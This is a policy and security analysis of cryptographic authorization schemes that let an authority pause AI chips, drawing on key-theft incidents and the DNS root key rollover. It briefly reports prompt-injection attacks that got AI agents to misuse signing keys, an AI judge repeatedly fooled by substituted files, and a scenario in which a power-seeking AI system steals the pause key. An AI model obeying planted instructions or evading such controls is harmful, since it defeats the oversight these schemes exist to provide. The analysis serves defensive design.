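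The operators' test network failed after problems that built up over nine months. It had 12 members in May 2023 and needed seven of them to sign. Two never completed the setup, another stopped updating its software and lost contact, and at a fourth, a new employee accidentally overwrote the key. The network kept signing with the remaining eight, one more than it needed. Then, on 21 February 2024, a software update broke some of the connections between them, and signing stopped for about 45 minutes (McClurg, 2024, *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*). A key holder should therefore raise the alarm when it loses its spare members, rather than wait until signing fails.

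The members had also planned to reshare the key that day, which required all of them to be online at once. They ran into more bugs, it was past midnight in Asia, and they gave up. McClurg blamed the software but also described "ceremony fatigue" among members who kept having to get up early or stay up late. The team's remedy was new software that lets each member take part at any time during a week. An institution with weekly ceremonies would face the same fatigue.

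These records are encouraging for a key holder that signs automatically, but less informative about one where people decide each week whether to sign. In both networks, the computers keep signing until somebody intervenes, and Tor's authorities and drand's members never have to consider going a year without signing.

### Preparing for missed signatures delays a stop

To tolerate a missed signature, the key holder has to store usable authorizations in advance. It can't cancel them afterwards, because the chips will accept any valid signature for the right period. The consequences of this depend on where the spare authorizations are when somebody decides to stop the chips.

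| Arrangement | How late a signature can be | How long chips run after a decision to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One-week authorizations, released as each falls due | No delay | Up to 1 week |
| Two-week authorizations, released every week | 1 week | 1 to 2 weeks |
| One-week authorizations, with 12 more in the key holder's safe | 12 weeks | Up to 1 week, or 13 if someone releases the reserve |
| One-week authorizations, with 12 more already in owners' hands | 12 weeks | 12 to 13 weeks |

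The DNS root uses both long validity periods and a reserve of key sets signed in advance. Each ceremony normally produces nine signed sets for the coming quarter. In the schedule that CircleID printed for late 2022, each set was valid for 21 days and the next took effect after ten, so Verisign could have been 11 days late with a set before anything failed. This overlap has almost no downside for the DNS, because nobody wants to be able to switch it off quickly. For AI chips, each day of overlap would delay the start of a pause by a day.

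A reserve in a safe delays a stop only if someone releases it, so it is the best protection for a key holder that can guard it. Guarding the reserve may be harder than guarding the key. An HSM never releases its key, but an authorization is a short string of characters, and a photograph of it would work as well as the original. When a pause began, the key holder could burn its reserve in front of witnesses, but it could not prove that nobody had copied it.

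A shorter reserve limits the damage if it is stolen. If each authorization names a week and the chips track the date, a stolen 12-week reserve lets them run for at most 12 more weeks. A reserve as long as ICANN's in 2020 would cover 39 weeks, most of a one-year pause. The cases above suggest that two or three weeks should cover most breakdowns, since Tor's disruption lasted 30 hours and IANA's jammed safe took three days. The pandemic took longer to deal with. ICANN first saw a risk to its April ceremony in February and took about two months to arrange a different kind of ceremony, though it had no reason to rush because the deadline was in July. A reserve of eight to ten weeks would have covered that too.

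If the chips require signatures from three bodies, each body can store a reserve of only its own signatures. A thief would then have to steal from all three. The bodies could also choose reserves that last for different lengths of time, since a body with only one site needs a longer reserve than a body with four.

Another option is to give the reserve to chip owners in a form they can't yet open. drand's newer networks let people encrypt a file so that anyone can read it, but only after the network has signed a chosen future round. A key holder could publish encrypted authorizations for the next ten weeks, and one would open each week even if the key holder could no longer operate. But nobody could prevent them from opening without stopping drand, so a pause would start ten weeks late. This suits a scheme whose designers fear accidental stops much more than delayed pauses.

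Under Petrie's 2024 design, chip owners could build up their own reserve of licences by requesting them for an idle chip and saving them for a pause. Petrie suggests that the regulator require proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before issuing more. The regulator can also choose how many licences each chip gets at a time, and has to balance owners' convenience against the ability to halt chips in an emergency.

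The nonces in the 2025 design prevent an owner from saving licences outside the chip, but the owner can still leave the chip on and idle, request licence after licence, and build up months of allowance inside it. A random nonce doesn't identify the chip that made it, so the key holder might not notice. The simplest remedy is probably to build a maximum allowance into the block.

### What to do without instructions

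If one authority decides and another institution signs, messages between them can get lost. Suppose this happens in one week out of 500. If the key holder signs only when told to, every lost message stops the chips, and this would happen in about 10 percent of years. If it signs unless told to stop, a lost message matters only when the authority orders a pause, and then the chips run a week longer than they should.

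Signing by default becomes dangerous during a pause. If the authority had to repeat its stop order every week for two years, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one order got lost and the key holder restarted the chips by mistake. The key holder should therefore sign by default only until it receives a stop order, and then refuse to sign until the authority explicitly cancels that order.

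Signing by default is still risky because someone who wanted to prevent a pause could jam the authority's communications, or persuade the key holder's staff that a genuine stop order was a forgery. The staff need a rule for doubtful orders. For instance, they could obey one for a week while they check it, but the world would then lose a week of computing if the order was a hoax and the staff didn't expose it before the next signature was due. Holding the signed authorization back until the last day gives them more time to check.

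The other risk is that the authority stops functioning, perhaps through a political crisis, and the key holder goes on signing for years with nobody in charge. To prevent that, the authority could renew the key holder's mandate every quarter. The key holder would sign each week unless told to stop, but only until the mandate ran out. If the authority always renewed a month before the deadline, both sides would notice a late renewal with a month left to fix the problem.

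The staff could prepare for a pause by practising with a second key that no chip accepts. They could rehearse how to handle stop orders, forged orders and a missing quorum. Members of drand do something similar when they try out their software on a test network first.

### How many people and sites weekly signing would take

A root key ceremony occupies at least seven people for about half a day. Holding one every week would take 182 person-days a year, less than one full-time job. Getting the right people to every session would be harder. If seven officers shared the work equally, each would attend 22 sessions a year. ICANN can use officers from around the world because each site normally needs them only twice a year. Officers for a weekly ceremony would have to live nearby and probably be paid, which would make them less independent.

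Holding one session a month and signing four or five weekly authorizations each time would reduce this to about five sessions a year per officer. Up to five unreleased authorizations would then be kept in a safe, which is a sensible reserve anyway. A monthly session looks like the best compromise for a broadcast scheme, with a smaller team releasing one authorization each week.

The key holder would need at least two sites and should alternate between them so that staff at both stay in practice. With seven officers and four people trained for each staff role, each site would need 23 people. On the 90 percent assumption, a session at one site would fail about once in 1,700 attempts, and both sites would fail to hold the same session about once in three million. The second figure is far too optimistic because a strike, an epidemic or a faulty HSM model could affect both sites.

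Most of the 46 people could have other jobs. Guarding the sites would take more labour than signing. One guard post staffed day and night needs about five people, so two posts at each site would need 20. Engineers, schedulers and managers might add ten. As a rough estimate, a broadcast key holder would employ 30 people full-time, or fewer if it rented space in a guarded data centre as ICANN does. Buterin's scheme would need three such institutions.

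A key holder that issued per-chip licences on demand would also need engineers on duty at all hours. Keeping two on duty at each of two sites would take another 20 people, not counting the staff who check applications or keep the register of chips.

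## Theft of keys by outside attackers

Guards and locked rooms do little to stop an attacker who breaks in through a computer network. They can get a wrongful signature by copying the key, by taking over the machine that tells the HSM what to sign, or by showing honest officers a false message. Hackers have used each of these methods against companies whose business depended on keeping their keys safe.

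### A copied key: Microsoft, 2023

When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's servers give them a signed token that lets them read their messages for a limited time. In May 2023, hackers began using a copied Microsoft key to make their own tokens. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that linked the hackers to China, reported in 2024 that the hackers had got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

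Microsoft never found out how the hackers got the key. It investigated 46 theories, including a dishonest employee and a secret quantum computer. It had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. But after replacing a key of this type caused a major outage, Microsoft stopped replacing them to prevent another, which left the old key in use. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open government and business accounts too.

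The State Department noticed the intrusion about a month after it began. It had paid for more detailed logs than most customers had, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes.

An authorization key should therefore stay in hardware that never releases it, although the HSM flaws described earlier make this protection incomplete. Chips should also accept each key only for its intended purpose. For example, a key that engineers use to test prototypes shouldn't unlock anything else.

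### A hijacked signing system: DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that signed certificates, the files a web browser uses to check that it has reached the real Google, for example. It kept its keys in HSMs in a heavily protected room. But the computers that sent requests to the HSMs could be reached from the company's internal network, and one weak password gave access to all of them, according to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated. DigiNotar had apparently left the HSMs' smart cards in place so that routine signing could run automatically.

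An intruder got into DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, made the first false certificate on 10 July and made at least 531 in all, without having to copy a key. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July. It cancelled the false certificates it could find but did not warn the public. It missed one for Google's websites, partly because its logs were on the same computers the intruder controlled. Somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. This continued until an Iranian user reported a browser warning in late August, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month.

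An intruder in the signing system could use the hardware security module (HSM) to sign licences without stealing the key. A key holder that signs by hand can prevent this by removing the HSM's authorization cards after each session and keeping the requesting computer off every network. A per-chip scheme that signs automatically can't do either, so it would have to rely on limits inside the HSM, such as a maximum number of licences per hour, and on logs that the intruder can't alter.

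### Binance, 2026

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. Accounts differ on whether they copied a key. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reported that the attacker had used an engineer's laptop to get into an internal service and submit withdrawals, and that there was no evidence of a leaked private key. In CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026), a lawyer compares the theft to hijacking the system that tells a vault to release its money. But the security firm Blockaid concluded that the attacker had a copy of a key. Its analysis, published in Chinese in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), describes a signature that gave the attacker's program control of one of Binance's main wallets.

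Binance's version seems more likely, because Binance could examine its own machines. Blockaid relied on public transaction records, where a valid signature looks the same whether the attacker copied the key or got Binance's system to use it. But Binance has a motive to deny a leak, so the question isn't completely settled.

The preparation took months. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, and The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report, describe the main steps from Binance's own investigation:

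- In June, an employee on the wallet team clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common programming tool. Binance detected this and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
- In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a fictitious company and downloaded a test assignment that contained malicious code.
- On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers.
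- Nine days later, they started the theft from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other.

Blockaid's monitoring raised an alarm in under two minutes, and Binance also had an internal alert. But the hackers emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft. Suspending withdrawals was not enough to stop them. Binance and its partners later froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

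Nobody can freeze an authorization for AI chips after it leaks, so fast detection would help much less than it would with stolen assets that can be frozen. The computers that staff use to read email and install software must have no connection to the signing machine.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new thing about the attack was that the victim had AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the other steps, from the fake recruiter to the reused credentials, were all familiar and that "none of it required a model". Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, instead blamed AI for making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Segal's view fits the known steps better, but the hackers may still have used AI to prepare. They won the engineer's trust with a social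 media account full of personal photos and videos, and Landymore wonders whether AI generated them.

Segal also notes that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting they looked for another job. He recommends promising in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. A key holder could easily adopt that rule.

### A false message: Bybit, 2025

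North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, on 21 February 2025. The money was in a multisignature wallet, which required several people to approve each transaction on their own hardware devices. Bybit prepared transactions on a website run by Safe, which made the wallet software. The forensic firms Sygnia and Verichains traced the theft to altered code on that website.

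The hackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer on 4 February, and two weeks later they changed how the website handled Bybit's wallet. It showed Bybit's signers an ordinary transfer but sent their devices a transaction that gave the hackers control of the wallet. The signers approved it, and within about two minutes the hackers had restored the original code.

In the attack on Bybit, no key leaked and every signer was honest, but the quorum gave no protection because all its members relied on the same website. Their hardware devices could have served as an independent check, but the code they displayed was hard to interpret, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said he had not fully checked it before he signed. An independent display is useful only if the officer can tell from it what the signature will do.

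### A quorum that one company controlled: Ronin, 2022

Ronin is a network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. In 2022, five of Ronin's nine validators had to sign any withdrawal to the Ethereum network. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them. In November 2021, when traffic was heavy, the organisation behind a fifth validator let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

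Hackers whom the FBI later linked to North Korea broke into Sky Mavis and obtained all five signatures. On 23 March 2022 they took about $620 million. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a customer could not withdraw money.

Suppose each validator had a 2 percent chance per year of having its key stolen, as in the earlier examples. If all nine had been independent, the chance of thieves stealing five keys in a year would have been about one in 2.7 million. Because breaking into one company was enough, the chance was about one in 50. Key holders should regularly check who can obtain each signature in practice, and any temporary permission should expire automatically.

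### How long the attacks went unnoticed

| Case | From first break-in to first misuse | From first misuse to discovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 23 days | 9 days, but 7 weeks for the Google certificate | Intercepted traffic from 300,000 addresses; bankruptcy |
| Ronin | Unclear | 6 days | $620 million |
| Microsoft | Unknown | About a month | Email of more than 500 people |
| Bybit | 17 days | Under 2 hours | $1.5 billion |
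| Binance | More than 4 months | Minutes | $6.3 billion |

Bybit and Binance noticed their thefts quickly because billions of dollars were visibly moving. The Ronin case shows that even a huge theft of money can go unnoticed if nobody is watching. At DigiNotar and Microsoft nothing went missing, and an outsider found the breach each company had overlooked. The theft of an authorization key would likewise leave nothing missing.

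### Why a weekly authorization is easier to check than a payment

A payment can go to anyone, for any amount, at any time. On Ethereum it can also run a program, and Bybit's signers would have had to understand that program to see what was wrong with the transaction. In a weekly broadcast authorization, only the week number needs to change, and it goes up by one each time, so anyone can work out the exact message for any future week.

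Before the first locked chip went on sale, the key holder could publish a short fingerprint of each of the 520 messages it expected to sign over ten years. Officers could bring a paper copy of the list to each signing session. Each officer could also bring a small device, ideally from a different manufacturer, that computes the fingerprint independently. They would sign only if the devices' results matched the list.

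An infected computer could still show the officers the right message and send the HSM a different one, or have it sign a second message that nobody had seen. The HSM should therefore have its own display and a counter of the signatures it has made. The officers would check that the counter had gone up by exactly one.

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested a similar idea on AI agents that can request signatures from secure hardware. If the operator registers the fingerprint of an approved document in advance, software can reject every other document without judging its content. If the operator can't know the document in advance, the system asks a person. They also had an AI model judge whether a request matched the operator's intentions. In 60 trials, an attacker substituted a file with a plausible name, and the model approved it every time.

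Officers can't tell from the message whether they should sign it, because the authorization for week 31 is the same whether or not there is a pause that week. They depend on the stop order to know. The authority could sign its stop orders with a separate key, but that key would need protection too.

Per-chip licences are much harder to check. Nobody could list the licences in Petrie's 2025 design in advance, because their nonces are random. Software could compare the licences in his 2024 design with a register of approved chips, but an intruder might alter the register.

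### Offline machines and different software

Keeping the signing computer offline would have blocked the route that the DigiNotar intruder took. But an offline computer usually still receives files on a portable drive, which can carry malicious software. A broadcast key holder could avoid using a drive by having an officer type the week number on a keypad and having the computer display the signature as a QR code for a camera to read. A per-chip scheme has far too much data to transfer this way.

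If several bodies must sign, they should not all depend on one supplier's software, as Bybit's signers did. Writing several independent programs is expensive for a complicated system such as an exchange, but a program that builds and checks a weekly authorization could be very short. Each of Buterin's three bodies could write its own and have the other two examine it. They could compare fingerprints before signing, and a mismatch would reveal a fault or intrusion in at least one of them.

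### Public logs of signatures

A key holder could also publish every signature in a log that anyone can add to, where deleting an entry would be noticed. After the DigiNotar attack, Google engineers developed such a system, Certificate Transparency, for website certificates. Google's Chrome browser now rejects new public certificates that lack evidence of being logged.

If AI chips didn't check the log, a thief with a copied key would not record the signatures made with it. Buterin's optional requirement that signatures appear on a blockchain would force the thief to publish them. A wrongful authorization would still work, but governments would know about it and could send inspectors to the data centres. But the chips would stop if the log failed. If the log used its own signing key, a thief who stole both keys could create a false log entry and show it only to the chips.

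An institution can detect some wrongful signatures without making the chips depend on a log. Browsers used to send requests to DigiNotar's server to check whether certificates were still valid, and investigators found requests about certificates that the company had no record of issuing. AI chips could similarly store a fingerprint of each authorization they accept, and inspectors could check whether any were missing from the log. During a broadcast pause the test is simpler, because no valid authorization for that week should exist. If a locked chip is running, someone has either obtained a wrongful authorization or defeated the lock.

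With per-chip licences, inspectors could check a random sample. If one licence in 1,000 were wrongful, a sample of 5,000 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one. But a thief would try to keep chips with wrongful licences away from inspectors, so the real chance would be lower.

Comparing the log with the HSM's counter is a useful extra check, but it detects only signatures made on that HSM. It would reveal an intrusion like DigiNotar's but miss one like Microsoft's, where the thieves could sign on their own computers.

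### What AI-assisted attackers change

AI makes some familiar attacks cheaper and more convincing. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links North Korean groups to thefts in which they used AI to deceive staff, create fake audio or video, and scan for software flaws. It reports that losses from all cryptocurrency hacks that year had passed $600 million by April. According to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses*, Binance's research arm has estimated that AI is twice as good at exploiting flaws as at detecting them. This is one company's rough estimate, but attackers do have an advantage because they need only one flaw.

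Fake audio makes telephone checks less reliable, such as the call in which IANA's staff confirm the fingerprint of Verisign's file. For a weekly authorization, a published list of fingerprints would make such a call unnecessary. Stop orders can't be published in advance, so officers should confirm them in person or with a signature, not by recognizing a voice.

Attackers can automate the search for software flaws, which makes large, connected programs riskier. The key holder can run the same searches on its own software before using it, and a short program on an offline computer gives an attacker less to search.

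A key holder's own AI tools may be a greater danger, as they were at Binance. Sambrook and Sovio planted instructions in material that AI agents read while working. Without safeguards, about 18 percent of the attacks got the agent to misuse a signing key. With all their safeguards, none did. The hardware kept the key secret, but it could not distinguish legitimate requests from those caused by planted instructions. The simplest precaution for a broadcast scheme is to give AI agents no access to the signing machine.

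### Planning for a state attacker

The owners of idle chips would have a motive to steal an authorization key. If a chip can earn $2 an hour, the owners of a million chips would lose $336 million in each week of a pause, or about $17.5 billion in a year. A criminal would find it hard to sell a broadcast authorization more than a few times, because any buyer could copy it and pass it on. Per-chip licences would be easier to sell, since each works on only one chip.

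A state could use a stolen key without selling anything, by running its own data centres secretly while its rivals' chips stood idle. It might also steal a key as insurance if it merely suspected that a rival had one. Petrie mentions a scenario in which a pause begins because developers have found that their AI systems seek power. Such a system could also have a motive to steal the key.

In his 2025 paper, Petrie mainly plans for a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend on unlocking chips, and treats defending against a hostile state as a more ambitious standard. That priority makes sense for attacks on the chips themselves, which must be repeated on each chip. But a stolen key could unlock every chip that accepts it, so a state would have good reason to assign its best people to stealing one. States already make this kind of effort for much smaller gains. US authorities have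 blamed North Korea for the Ronin, Bybit and Binance thefts, although North Korea denies carrying out the last, and the review board linked the Microsoft intrusion to China.

Key holders should therefore plan for a state attacker from the start. Microsoft failed to meet that standard with far more money than a key holder is likely to have, but its systems had to issue tokens around the clock for a huge number of users. A per-chip key holder would have most of the same difficulties, while a broadcast key holder's key is much easier to defend. Both should still assume that a state may eventually steal a key, and have some way to replace it.

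## Replacing a key that chips already trust

After a theft, a key holder can create a new private key in an afternoon, but getting a million chips to accept the new key and reject the old one is harder. Under Petrie's 2025 design, chips already on sale cannot switch keys because the public key is part of their circuits.

### Public keys in silicon and in firmware

Petrie would put the public key in mask ROM, a type of memory whose contents the factory prints onto the silicon with the rest of the circuit. He prefers this to antifuses, tiny links that the manufacturer sets permanently with a high voltage after making the chip, because a careless or dishonest worker could set them to the wrong key in thousands of chips. Inspectors can read a key in mask ROM by taking a few chips apart, but nobody can ever change it.

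In Petrie's 2024 design, the chipmaker can replace the regulator's public key with a firmware update. But the chip checks the update against another public key, fixed in the hardware, so there is still one key that nobody can replace. An authorization key may have to sign every week, but this update key might sign only once in several years, so its holders could keep it in a vault and require seven of nine people to open it.

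But updates need the owner's cooperation. During a pause, an owner with access to a stolen authorization key would want to keep the old firmware, which still accepts that key. To prevent this, chips would have to lock when their firmware got too old, as in Aarne and Petrie's scheme with three-month updates. The institution would then have to sign with the update key on schedule too, and could no longer leave it in a vault for years.

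### Options for the chip designer

A designer who hardwires the public keys has to prepare for theft and loss before the first chip leaves the factory.

| Option | After theft of a key | After destruction of a key | After expulsion of a holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hardwired key | Thief can unlock every chip | Every chip stops for good | Holder can still sign if it kept the key |
| Five keys, any three needed | Thief needs two more | The others carry on | Its key still counts |
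| Standby key at another institution | No help | Standby takes over | Standby takes over, but the old key still works |
| Keys that each cover a fixed period | Stolen key stops working when its period ends | Chips stop until the next period | Its key stops working when its period ends |
| Separate keys for batches | One batch is exposed | One batch stops for good | Later batches omit its key |
| Revocation | Cancels the key, unless the thief has a quorum | No help | Cancels its key |
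| Resharing | Helps if the thief has too few shares to sign | Helps if enough shares survive | Removes the holder, if the others erase their old shares |

A standby key protects against losing the main key in a fire, but it gives thieves a second target. If each key has a 2 percent chance of being stolen per year, the chance that at least one of the two is stolen is nearly 4 percent. The designer could make chips ignore the standby key until they had gone eight weeks without an authorization. But a chip can't distinguish a lost key from a deliberate pause, so the standby key would also start working eight weeks into a pause. Its holder would need the same protection as the main key's holder and would have to be subject to the same stop orders.

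Chips could trust one key for the first two years, another for the next two, and so on. They would then stop accepting a stolen key when its period ended, without needing any message. This works only if the chips can track the date. The private keys for later periods also have to exist before the chips are made, so somebody must guard them unused for years.

The separate batch keys that Petrie suggests would also let the chipmaker phase out an expelled holder's key, though slowly. If chips last five years and sales are steady, 60 percent of the chips in use would still accept that key two years after the expulsion. If sales double every year, about 23 percent would. But with mask ROM, each batch needs at least one new mask, the expensive stencil that prints the circuit. Batch keys would also let a key holder stop one batch while letting others run, which would undermine Buterin's all-or-nothing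 rule if one country had bought most of that batch. The chipmaker could reduce that problem by selling every batch in every country.

A revocation is a signed message telling each chip to stop accepting a particular key, which the chip records permanently. An owner who benefits from a stolen key won't pass the message on, so the key holders should put it inside an authorization the chip needs to keep running. Suppose a chip needs three of five keys and a thief has one. The honest holders can include the revocation in next week's authorization. Revocation stops being useful if the thief has three keys, because the thief can then authorize the chip alone and its owner never has to let the revocation in.

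The chip must also be able to write the record. Petrie notes that antifuses depend on a high-voltage source outside the security block, which an attacker might disable, so the block should check that the record was written before it accepts the authorization. Someone who stole the power to revoke could cancel every good key, so chips should refuse any revocation that would leave too few keys to sign.

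For a broadcast scheme, the best combination is probably five keys with a three-key quorum, revocation inside the authorizations, and resharing within each institution. If one key were stolen and another destroyed in a fire, the remaining three would be just enough for a quorum.

### How the DNS root changed its key

Changing the internet's DNS root key is the best-measured example of replacing a key that millions of machines trust. The dates below come from IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, its notice *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) and its schedule of *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

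| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA creates the new key |
| 24 July 2024 | IANA publishes details of the new public key on its website |
| 11 January 2025 | The new public key appears in the root zone, in a list signed by the old key |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically should start to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over the signing |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA is due to revoke the old key |
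| 22 March 2027 | IANA is due to remove the old public key from the root zone |
| 29 April 2027 | IANA is due to delete the old private key |

Resolvers are the computers that look up internet names, and many of them check the signatures. A resolver that updates automatically accepts a new root key only after seeing it for 30 days in lists signed with the old key. Without the wait, someone who stole the old key could announce a replacement that these resolvers would trust immediately. The wait gives IANA time to notice the false key and publish a correct list.

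Some resolvers report which root keys they trust. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) states that more than 95 percent of these had the new key by July 2026. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) describes a different test with a much lower result. The test used online advertisements to make people's browsers look up special names. In April 2026, it found that under 20 percent of users whose resolvers check signatures had resolvers that trusted the new key. APNIC considered this result improbable. The test relied on failed lookups, and a computer responds to a failed lookup by trying another resolver, which makes the result hard to interpret.

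The change in October went well, which suggests that the 95 percent figure was much closer to the truth. ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the change as planned and was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no major disruption in the first days, but described an administrator whose older servers could no longer look up signed names, leaving email undelivered. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, traced missing images on Reddit to a one-year-old router. Its latest firmware, from August 2026, still trusted only the old key, even though the new key had been in the root zone for 21 months.

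Chip owners would have different incentives from resolver operators. A resolver that misses the new key stops working properly, so its operator wants the update. An AI chip that misses a revocation keeps accepting a stolen key, and its owner may want it to. Wessels and Arends found that even among resolvers, about 3.5 percent of those reporting still listed a root key that IANA had revoked in 2019. The same share of a million AI chips would be 35,000, and Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more.

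### Changing the root key in an emergency

The planned change will take three years, from creating the new key to deleting the old one. In an emergency, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) allows 48 hours to publish an interim key and 90 days to hold a ceremony for a permanent one. Network operators must get at least 30 days' notice before the root depends on the new key. A thief could use the old key for much of that time.

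Theft and loss require different procedures. If someone has copied the key, IANA still has it and can use it to sign both the new key and the old key's revocation. If IANA has lost the key, it can do neither, and operators have to install the new key by hand. Verisign would still have signatures for at least 33 days, barely longer than the notice period. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) provides for creating a temporary key in an HSM elsewhere, on camera, if staff can't reach either of the usual sites.

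A standby key makes replacement faster. While the new root key was on standby, IANA could have switched to it early. But IANA will have no standby key after it revokes the old key in January 2027, because it doesn't plan to create the next one until 30 April. A key holder for AI chips should have a standby key at all times.

DNSSEC-Tools' *Emergency KSK Rollover (KSK Compromise)*, a guide for ordinary DNS operators, accepts some disruption after a key is stolen, treating forged data as more serious than a period when nobody can verify genuine data. For AI chips, a wrongful signature would likewise be more serious than an interruption if there were a pause in effect, but in an ordinary week the interruption would do more harm.

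### How long elliptic-curve signatures will last

A large quantum computer could compute an elliptic-curve private key from the public key, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. No such machine exists. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the largest quantum computers have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Physical qubits make errors, so a long calculation needs many of them for each reliable qubit.

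Estimates of how large a quantum computer would need to be to break a key have fallen. A 2022 estimate was 317 million physical qubits to break one within an hour. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that fewer than 500,000 could do it in minutes. They studied the curve that Bitcoin uses, but an attack on another curve of the same size should be broadly similar. They withheld the details of their method and published a cryptographic proof that it exists.

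Slower machines might need fewer qubits. IonQ, which sells quantum computers, has modelled an attack that uses 20,000 qubits and takes just under 26 days. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) lists a paper that puts the minimum for Shor's algorithm at 10,000 qubits. A thief trying to intercept a Bitcoin payment has only minutes, so Babbush and colleagues expect slow machines to threaten only keys whose public half has been exposed for a long time. An authorization key is exposed in this way because its public half is in every chip. Breaking the key once would unlock all the chips, so an attack would still be worthwhile if it took 26 days.

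Attackers with more time can also use a less reliable machine. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to replace one long calculation with 102 shorter ones. The largest is just over a quarter the size of the original, by the paper's measure of qubits times operations, but the total work is almost nine times greater.

These figures don't show when anyone will build the machine, but a public key that a designer chooses in 2027 might be built into chips that go on sale in 2029 and are still in use in 2036.

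ICANN faces a similar choice with fewer constraints. Its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would move the root from RSA, an older algorithm, to ECDSA, with both in use for about two years. A quantum computer could break either, but ICANN can change the algorithm again later.

### Choosing a signature algorithm

The recent discoveries by AI companies are another reason to leave elliptic curves. In December 2026, the National Security Agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum algorithms for US national security systems, and new purchases for those systems face a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). The advice surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new (*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*,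 2026).

NIST has approved several alternatives. The table gives the smallest standard versions of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and a version of LMS that can make 1,024 signatures.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 33 bytes | 64 bytes | A quantum computer could break it |
| ML-DSA | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | Relatively new mathematics |
| SLH-DSA | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Large signatures, slow to make |
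| LMS | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | A fixed number of signatures |

SLH-DSA and LMS rely only on hash functions, which compute message fingerprints. Cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades and know of no quantum attack that would break a good one. An LMS key is a collection of one-time keys, and if a device signs two different messages with the same one, an outsider may be able to forge a signature. Restoring an old backup could cause this reuse, so NIST forbids devices from exporting LMS private keys. Instead of backing up the key, a key holder can spread the one-time keys over several devices at the start.

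LMS suits a weekly broadcast scheme well. Ten years of authorizations take 520 signatures, about half of what the version in the table can make, and the LMS public key is small enough to hardwire. For two billion licences a day, ML-DSA would be more practical, but its signatures alone would total nearly five terabytes a day, compared with 0.13 terabytes for ECDSA.

The safest choice is to make chips require two signatures from different families, such as ECDSA and LMS. If either signature were enough, an attacker would only need to break the weaker one. But losing either private key would stop the chips, so each key needs its own spares.

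Petrie's mix of algorithms across security blocks has a similar effect, since a chip with only some of its blocks unlocked is useless. He would also like a few blocks to use no cryptography. Such a block might share 10,000 secret bits with the key holder, and each licence would have to reveal 50 that the block picked at random. About 100 licences over five years would expose half the secret, but even then, forging a licence would take about a year at one guess per second. This works only for per-chip licences. The secrets for a million chips with one such block each would fill little more than a gigabyte, so a thief could copy them onto a memory stick.

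### When every copy of a key is gone

If a scheme depends on one hardwired key and every copy of that key is destroyed, the chips stop when the last authorization runs out. A ten-week reserve would only delay this by ten weeks. The chips' owners could not install a new key by hand, as operators of DNS resolvers could with a new root key, so they would have to buy new chips. Replacing a million chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, and factories might need years to make them.

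The quorum rule has a large effect on the risk that chips stop for good during their lifetime. Suppose each key has a 1 percent chance per year of being permanently lost, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance that the chips stop for good is 26 percent if all three keys must sign, 2.6 percent if two of three are enough, and 0.75 percent if three of five are enough. One percent may be too pessimistic for a well-run institution, but IACR lost one of its three key parts in a single election.

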